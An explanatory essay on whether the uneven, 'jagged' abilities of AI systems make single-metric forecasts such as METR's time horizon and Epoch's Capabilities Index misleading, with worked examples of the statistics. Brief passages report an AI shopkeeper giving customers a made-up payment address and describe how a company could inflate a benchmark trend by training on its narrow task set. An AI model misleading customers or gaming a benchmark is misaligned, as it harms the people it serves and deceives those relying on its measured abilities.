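# Does the jaggedness of AI capabilities make single-metric progress forecasts misleading?

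## What jagged capabilities are and how they could mislead a forecast

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks that seem about equally hard to people. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can nearly always count the cups on a table, so people tend to infer the easy ability from the hard one. With AI systems that inference fails. In November 2026 a computer check confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had stood open since the nineteenth century. That same month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published a picture question that models from several companies get wrong: how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them? (Four.)

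Much forecasting of AI progress relies on a single metric. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into a single scale. Forecasters assume that the past trend in such a metric will continue in some stated form, and estimate when it will reach a level they care about. Whether jaggedness makes these forecasts misleading depends on the kind of unevenness and the purpose of the forecast.

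### The consulting experiment

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Organization Science* published the final version of the study in March 2026. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner credits the term to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who co-wrote the study, and says that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped popularize it.

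*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 BCG consultants. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline, and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4 (the most capable model available in mid-2023), or GPT-4 plus a short course in prompting.

Of the consultants, 385 worked on up to 18 tasks around launching a new shoe, such as proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 got a business case in which they had to recommend the company brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and all the material.

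| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompting course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, rated 1–10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, rated 1–10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

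On the shoe tasks, AI made the consultants about 25% faster and their work about 32% better. On the brand case it also made them faster, but they were right 19 percentage points less often on average. More worrying, graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even among wrong recommendations. A consultant couldn't tell from how the output read whether AI was suited to the task. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to consultants relying too much on GPT-4's analysis and following it to the wrong brand.

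The experiment supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. The researchers designed the brand case to defeat GPT-4 and pretested it until it did, so this single case can't show how common such failures are. It does show that GPT-4 can improve people's work on one realistic assignment and harm it on another designed to be comparably complex. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also write that the frontier "is jagged, but it is not fixed." Their percentages describe 2023, and newer models have long superseded GPT-4.

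### What Mollick and Karpathy made of it

Jaggedness may stop mattering as AI improves. Mollick discusses this objection, which he attributes to Tomas Pueyo, in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. In Pueyo's view, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so AI eventually surpasses humans even at the tasks it is worst at.

Mollick replies that a system works only as well as its worst component. One team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (large syntheses of medical studies) in two days, which would traditionally take about twelve work-years. But the model couldn't open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. These limitations accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but the process still needed a human expert.

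Mollick calls such a weak point a bottleneck. When a lab fixes one, the tasks it was holding back become possible at once. For example, models could write the content of a slide deck for more than a year before image generation became good enough to make the slides, and then the whole task became feasible quite suddenly. Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks rather than the benchmarks. This seems to describe accurately how AI becomes useful, but it's hard to forecast with because he also expects little warning before a bottleneck breaks, whereas a trend line at least gives a date. He doesn't reject trend lines, though. In a 2026 interview with Sana Labs, he said that exponential growth had barely slowed and that the abilities remained jagged.

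Karpathy calls the same pattern "jagged intelligence" and puts more emphasis on its cause. In a 2025 post, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, he wrote that language models' abilities "spike" near subjects where a computer can check the answers. He therefore described the same model as both "a genius polymath and a confused and cognitively challenged grade schooler."

In October 2025 Karpathy said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant roughly an AI one could hire in place of an employee, was about a decade away. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes the gaps he gave as reasons. AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software tools, weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what someone tells them. In Karpathy's own work, coding agents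 did well on boilerplate but kept misreading the code of nanochat, a project of his with an unusual structure, as if it followed the usual conventions. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

Karpathy changed part of this view after about two months. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts how he went from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession." According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent had built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still complained, The Decoder reported elsewhere, that agents wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to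 help launch a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on training (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

It's not clear that Karpathy's reversal retracts his ten-year forecast, since the reversal concerned coding agents and the forecast was about an AI that could stand in for an employee, including by learning on the job. He also still thinks AI's abilities are very uneven. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, summarizes an October 2026 post in which he describes AI as strongest where work is digital, checkable and commercially valuable. The episode should make people on both sides a bit uneasy, because Karpathy had good grounds for listing the weaknesses he did, but the list was a poor guide to how soon one of them would be fixed.

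Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, jokingly calls the current state of AI "artificial jagged intelligence," or AJI. In a 2025 interview that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, he described an "AJI phase" of dramatic progress in which anyone can still easily find a numerical error or a miscounted letter. The word "phase" suggests that jaggedness is temporary, but Mollick expects it to remain a big part of AI.

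### Why the abilities come out uneven

One explanation for jaggedness long predates language models. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, yet could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent (Moravec guessed less than 100,000 years old) and evolution has had little time to improve it. On this account, how hard a task feels to people reflects how well evolution prepared them for it and is a bad measure of how much computation it takes, so there was never much reason to expect the same tasks to be easy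 for machines.

Karpathy favors the other explanation, which is about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works when there is a reliable checker that is easy to run. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, but nobody has a comparable checker for the quality of advice or an essay. Karpathy adds that companies also concentrate their effort on business software and security because these bring in far more revenue than casual chat.

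Both explanations probably contribute, since neither covers every case. Only the training argument explains why programming would run ahead of essay writing. But it explains the coffee mug example less well, because "four" is as easy to check as any sum. Moravec's argument fits that example better, because people count objects in a cluttered scene without effort.

Verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and reliably, are convenient both for training AI and for building benchmarks. If the training explanation is right, the benchmarks behind a forecast's trend line will tend to test AI on the tasks it does best.

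### How far the holes have closed

Humanity's First Exam is a recent attempt to measure what AI models do worst instead of what they do best. It has 544 questions in 20 categories, grouped in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues collected AI blunders that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a seed question only if it was easy for people, if a failure would look absurd, and if at least one of five models then in use failed it at least once in four tries. They applied that last filter in May and June 2026. Because it selected questions that at least one model had already failed, error rates on ordinary easy questions are presumably lower.

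Even so, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their scores drop to an average of 85.8% when they must be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Much of a drop that size could be arithmetic, since four independent tries that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a system unattended, and it was far larger for lower-ranked models. Kelly and colleagues found that the gap between how often a model solved a family at least once and how often it did so consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

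Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the trouble lies more in what the model takes from the image than in how it reasons afterwards. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses. By November, the best models had mostly stopped making the mistakes people joked about in spring 2026, when measured on a single try, but they remained weak at visual perception and still had a small error rate that adds up.

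### Three ways one line can mislead

A single trend line can hide differences in level between capabilities. Suppose one model scores 80% on both programming and reading charts, while another scores 100% on programming and 60% on reading charts. Their averages are identical, but someone whose job is reading charts would be much worse off with the second. Forecasters can correct for these differences fairly easily if they hold steady. If chart reading always trails programming by two years, a forecaster can predict it by shifting the programming line two years later.

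That repair fails when abilities improve at different rates. Suppose the length of programming task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and the length of chart-reading task doubles every twelve. After two years the first has grown 64-fold and the second fourfold. The delay between them is no longer constant, and a line through their average will mostly follow the faster one. As a real example, Mollick cites a group of scientists who mapped AI abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics and reasoning, but very little in memory.

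The remaining problem is that a test's tasks may not represent the work that someone wants to forecast. If BCG had tried GPT-4 only on the shoe tasks and projected the result onto consulting in general, it would have expected better work on every task, and the brand case would have surprised it. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear way to check the answer, but a lot of paid work has neither. Wiblin counts the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Toner gives a small example of an AI system that ran a shop for Anthropic's staff and made mistakes that a rising score on arithmetic questions would not have predicted. It sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

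## METR's time horizon and what happens when it is extended

METR devised the time horizon to get around two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. A score of 70% on one test can't be compared with 40% on another, and models now max out individual tests so quickly that few trend lines last long. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, which gives tasks of very different difficulty a common unit. Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, has described the measure as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

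### From stopwatch to trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with how long people take to complete 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task takes about an hour, such as writing a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The longest take a full day's work or more. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. The researchers estimated the lengths of tasks that had no usable timings.

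They then ran each model about eight times on every task and scored each run as a success or a failure. How long the model took doesn't count. For each model they fitted a curve relating success to task length:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

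METR usually states the steepness as β, the drop in the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. Dividing that by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a b of about 0.87 in the formula above. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so (t/h)^0.87 must equal 1/4, which makes t about a fifth of h. For a model with a four-hour horizon, that is 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The same model would complete about one in five 20-hour tasks.

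The last step is to plot the horizons by release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. On the best-fitting line, horizons doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that horizons would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

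About nine months after the study, its first author, Thomas Kwa, listed common misreadings of the time horizon in a METR note. One is that an AI with a four-hour horizon works alone for four hours, when it usually finishes much sooner. Another is that people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better, and Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

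The 50% figure also hides jaggedness within the test itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If success depended only on task length and luck, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So to a large extent, a model with a four-hour horizon solves some four-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having a 50% chance on each.

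The time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code, and the AI results were consistent with the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon may therefore correspond to an hour or less of work for someone who knows the project well.

### A shorter doubling time

The doubling time has shortened since the first study, but the size of the change depends on the trend's start date. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks, on which horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model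 capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is about half the original seven months but longer than January's 89 days, so these estimates don't show a steady acceleration.

Some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. For mostly the same models, the time horizon since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests.

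By early 2026 the suite was also running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected one forecast. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

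The November update used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. That's close to Cotra's original forecast, but the change of tasks makes it hard to say whether the forecast was right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the January suite. A year of doubling every 3.6 months would take that to about 54 hours, twice the figure METR reports. Presumably the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length, so horizons from different suites aren't comparable without some adjustment.

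At the new pace, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in nine or ten months, around September 2027. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would take until about mid-2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold growth a year, so that slowdown hadn't shown up in the trend by November.

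METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks. But a forecaster can't extend a trend from a count of zero useful designs, which could stay at zero for years or rise with the next model.

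### Other abilities, other lines

METR's tasks are mostly software, so an obvious way to test its trend line is to measure time horizons for other abilities. In the note on misreadings, Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen) are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

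With exponential growth, a 40-fold gap amounts to a fairly short delay. The weaker ability needs about 5.3 doublings to reach the level where software is today. If both abilities double every 3.6 months, that takes about 19 months, and the lag stays at 19 months from then on.

If the computer-use horizon doubles only every 7.2 months, it will take about 38 months to reach today's software horizon. By then the software horizon will have grown 1,600-fold, widening the gap between the two from 40-fold to 1,600-fold.

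METR's cross-domain comparison suggests that abilities improve at different rates. Across nine benchmarks, the time horizon's doubling time ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. At those rates, the horizon would grow almost 800-fold in two years on the fastest-improving benchmark and less than threefold on the slowest. These estimates are rougher than METR's main one because, for some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and assumed that success fell off with task length as steeply as on its own tasks.

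METR also left out of its main analysis the benchmarks on which how long a task takes humans barely predicted AI success. Nguyen and Fithian mention video understanding as one area where METR found a weak relationship. Excluding these benchmarks was statistically right, since a horizon means little if models fail short tasks as often as long ones. But it can remove the most jagged abilities from the comparison because they are too jagged to measure this way.

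There is also reassuring evidence. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. Epoch AI found a recent speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

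A critic's comment at Transformer argues that agreement between METR's trend line and those from other benchmarks is weak evidence if they all share the same errors. The critic says that annotators guessed the task lengths on many of those benchmarks, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. This objection seems right, but it applies better to similarities between the benchmarks than to differences. Shared errors can't easily explain why one ability doubles every 2.5 months and another every 17 months.

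Human time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some paid work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. This still puzzles Kwa, because price ought to be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes.

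### How far to trust the slope

METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty rise at different rates across task lengths, and estimated each task's difficulty partly from which systems solved it. Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did.

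Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their data can't show whether the trend can be extended. The longest tasks they analyzed take 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond that. Horizons could grow quickly with little real improvement if difficulty levels off over a long range of task lengths, or stall while models keep getting better if it rises steeply. When they plotted an estimate of each system's ability that doesn't use units of time, it matched METR's original points almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general software ability than of the length of task that models can do.

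ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human timings instead in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late-November post on the forum LessWrong. METR treats each task's length as known exactly and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the timings changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

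The second kind of error matters fairly little for a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or just over four months at the November pace. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move a predicted date by only a year. An error in the slope moves the date more the further ahead one looks. One possible source of such an error is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. METR's March 2026 note gives a smaller example of an error that affects the slope. Correcting a modeling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less.

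The choice of a 50% threshold matters more than either correction. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The human-relative horizon is arguably closer to what an employer wants to know. But when the success curves for models and people lie close together, a small improvement in the model can greatly shift the point where they cross, so a very fast doubling time is weaker evidence of rapid improvement than it seems.

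*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* questions whether the data can settle the shape of the trend. It fits four statistical models to METR's January data. The models fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The paper also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high.

### If each doubling comes faster than the last

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. Part of the model extended METR's trend line. The model gave considerable weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before (10% less, in this model).

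That small change has a large effect. If the first doubling takes time D, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about 26 months, and the next ten take about 9. The starting horizon doesn't affect the total, so a horizon that starts at one second becomes infinite at the same time as one that starts at one hour. The rate of shortening matters a great deal, however. At 5% per doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, and at 15%, after about 27.

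An AI that could do any job a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. To reach that point, horizons would have to grow faster than any exponential. Kwa accepts this as a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, but the argument leaves open when that will start and how sharply the curve will bend.

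In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model, objecting that its superexponential curve runs to infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of the starting horizon, and that there was little evidence for that particular curve. The AI 2027 team accepted some of the criticisms and made corrections, but defended superexponential growth with the argument about infinite horizons. They later replaced the model with a more detailed one, though the difficulty remains. According to Kwa, changing only the parameter that controls how superexponential the growth is can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

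Early results fell below the steeper line. tdo (2025), in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader there pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year. At the turn of the year the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly one hour at the usual ratio between the two. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found extrapolated horizons far above those that AI companies measure in their own work. But Cotra's forecast from the ordinary exponential trend looked too slow within two months, so the evidence from 2025 conflicts with that from early 2026.

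In November 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who worked on the update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development substantially. The main evidence this time was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, rather than the shape of METR's curve. Weak visual ability may not hold such an AI back much, since it could do a lot of AI research in text and code. Poor judgment about which experiments are worth running would be a more serious obstacle, and METR's trend line provides little evidence of how quickly that judgment is improving.

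## Epoch's Capabilities Index and whether models have one general ability

METR's trend line is based mostly on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science, programming and video understanding, so one unusual ability should distort it less. But it still gives each model a single number, which only makes sense if a model's abilities rise and fall together.

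### Joining tests that few models share

Weak models all score near 0% on a hard benchmark, and strong models soon reach the top score on an easy one, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. But few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

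They joined these scores with a method close to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

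A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how the two compare in difficulty. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. Its capability is then 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. A model that scores 50% on the new benchmark must therefore be 20 points ahead of one that scores 50% on the old, even if the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

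The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them.

### Same index, different abilities

Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope. One model scores 88% and 50% on them, and another scores 69% on both. The formula predicts the same score on both tests for any given model. Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, so the prediction for the uneven model is its average score, 69%. Both models therefore get the same C, which is D + 0.8/α. The prediction for the uneven model is wrong by 19 percentage points on each test, but C does not reflect this error. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The two models would no longer tie exactly, but each would still get one capability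 number.

Real models can differ even more than this. In 2025 data from Epoch AI, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an index of 138.6. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the Claude model scored 40% and the Gemini model scored 73%.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number is a simplification, but defend it on the grounds that it works well. Its ranking roughly matches people's experience of the models, and the capability estimates account for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. That is a good match, but part of it must be due to the passage of time, since newer models do better on almost any measure.

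### Why benchmark scores move together

The main argument for a single scale is that benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch warns that the spread of release dates raises these figures. Models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will rank in much the same order on nearly any test.

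A high rank correlation between benchmarks is good evidence that one scale can rank models, but it is less useful for forecasting because it provides little evidence that the abilities improve at the same rate. For example, if each new model beats the previous one at both programming and chart reading, the rank correlation between the two is a perfect 1, even if programming improves much faster and the gap between them keeps widening.

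Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what the single scale leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively poor at video, visual reasoning and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

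Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything when it rises, or they may have many separate abilities that companies improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations, but forecasts would differ. If there is one deep ability, a skill that nobody tests should improve along with the index, whereas a separate ability will improve only if someone works on it. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, and the money that companies spend on specialized training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

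### Is there a general factor?

Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. A general factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of that correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

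Early results for language models were mixed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Together the factors explained 82% of the variation, although the statistical fit was fairly poor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that, according to Krakauer, explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

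Recent analyses put the figure higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor explaining 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Krakauer got 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks, and 77% after subtracting each benchmark's upward trend over time. Release dates therefore explain only part of the pattern.

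Size may explain much of the rest. Larger models, trained on more text, do better at most things, and this alone would make their scores correlate. Burnell and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 between model size and each of their three factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, and Kearns concludes that it was apparently a proxy for size.

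Shared training data could have a similar effect, since most companies train on overlapping collections of internet text. A model may do well in many subjects because its training text covers them all, so Ilić and Gignac prefer to speak of general achievement rather than intelligence.

The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in that later period. But the second figure comes from just four models, so the analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on that figure.

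AI capabilities can be jagged even if models share a very strong general factor. Factor analysis measures how models differ from each other, whereas jaggedness describes how their abilities compare with people's. If every model were equally bad at counting steaming coffee mugs, that weakness would cause no variation between models, so it would not show up in any factor.

### Four scales, and what a point means

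Adding people to the index shows this problem. Average people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single value of C can reproduce both of people's scores.

An extended version of the index, made in 2026, therefore estimates four abilities for each model or group of people: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long multi-step tasks, and older question-answering tests. At the end of August, it put the best models above every human group on science and about level with skilled generalists on long tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. The four scales also predicted held-out scores much better than one scale did.

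The extra detail depends more heavily on assumptions. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and their calculations didn't settle on one set of abilities until they assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by years. Forecasters who want to track abilities separately will often have too little data to do it well.

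Another objection, which applies to one scale as much as to four, is that the distances between models depend on the curve used to fit their benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two rises count as equal because the formula uses an S-shaped curve, which treats going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% on a benchmark as equal gains. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, so the scores show which model is ahead much more reliably than how far ahead it is.

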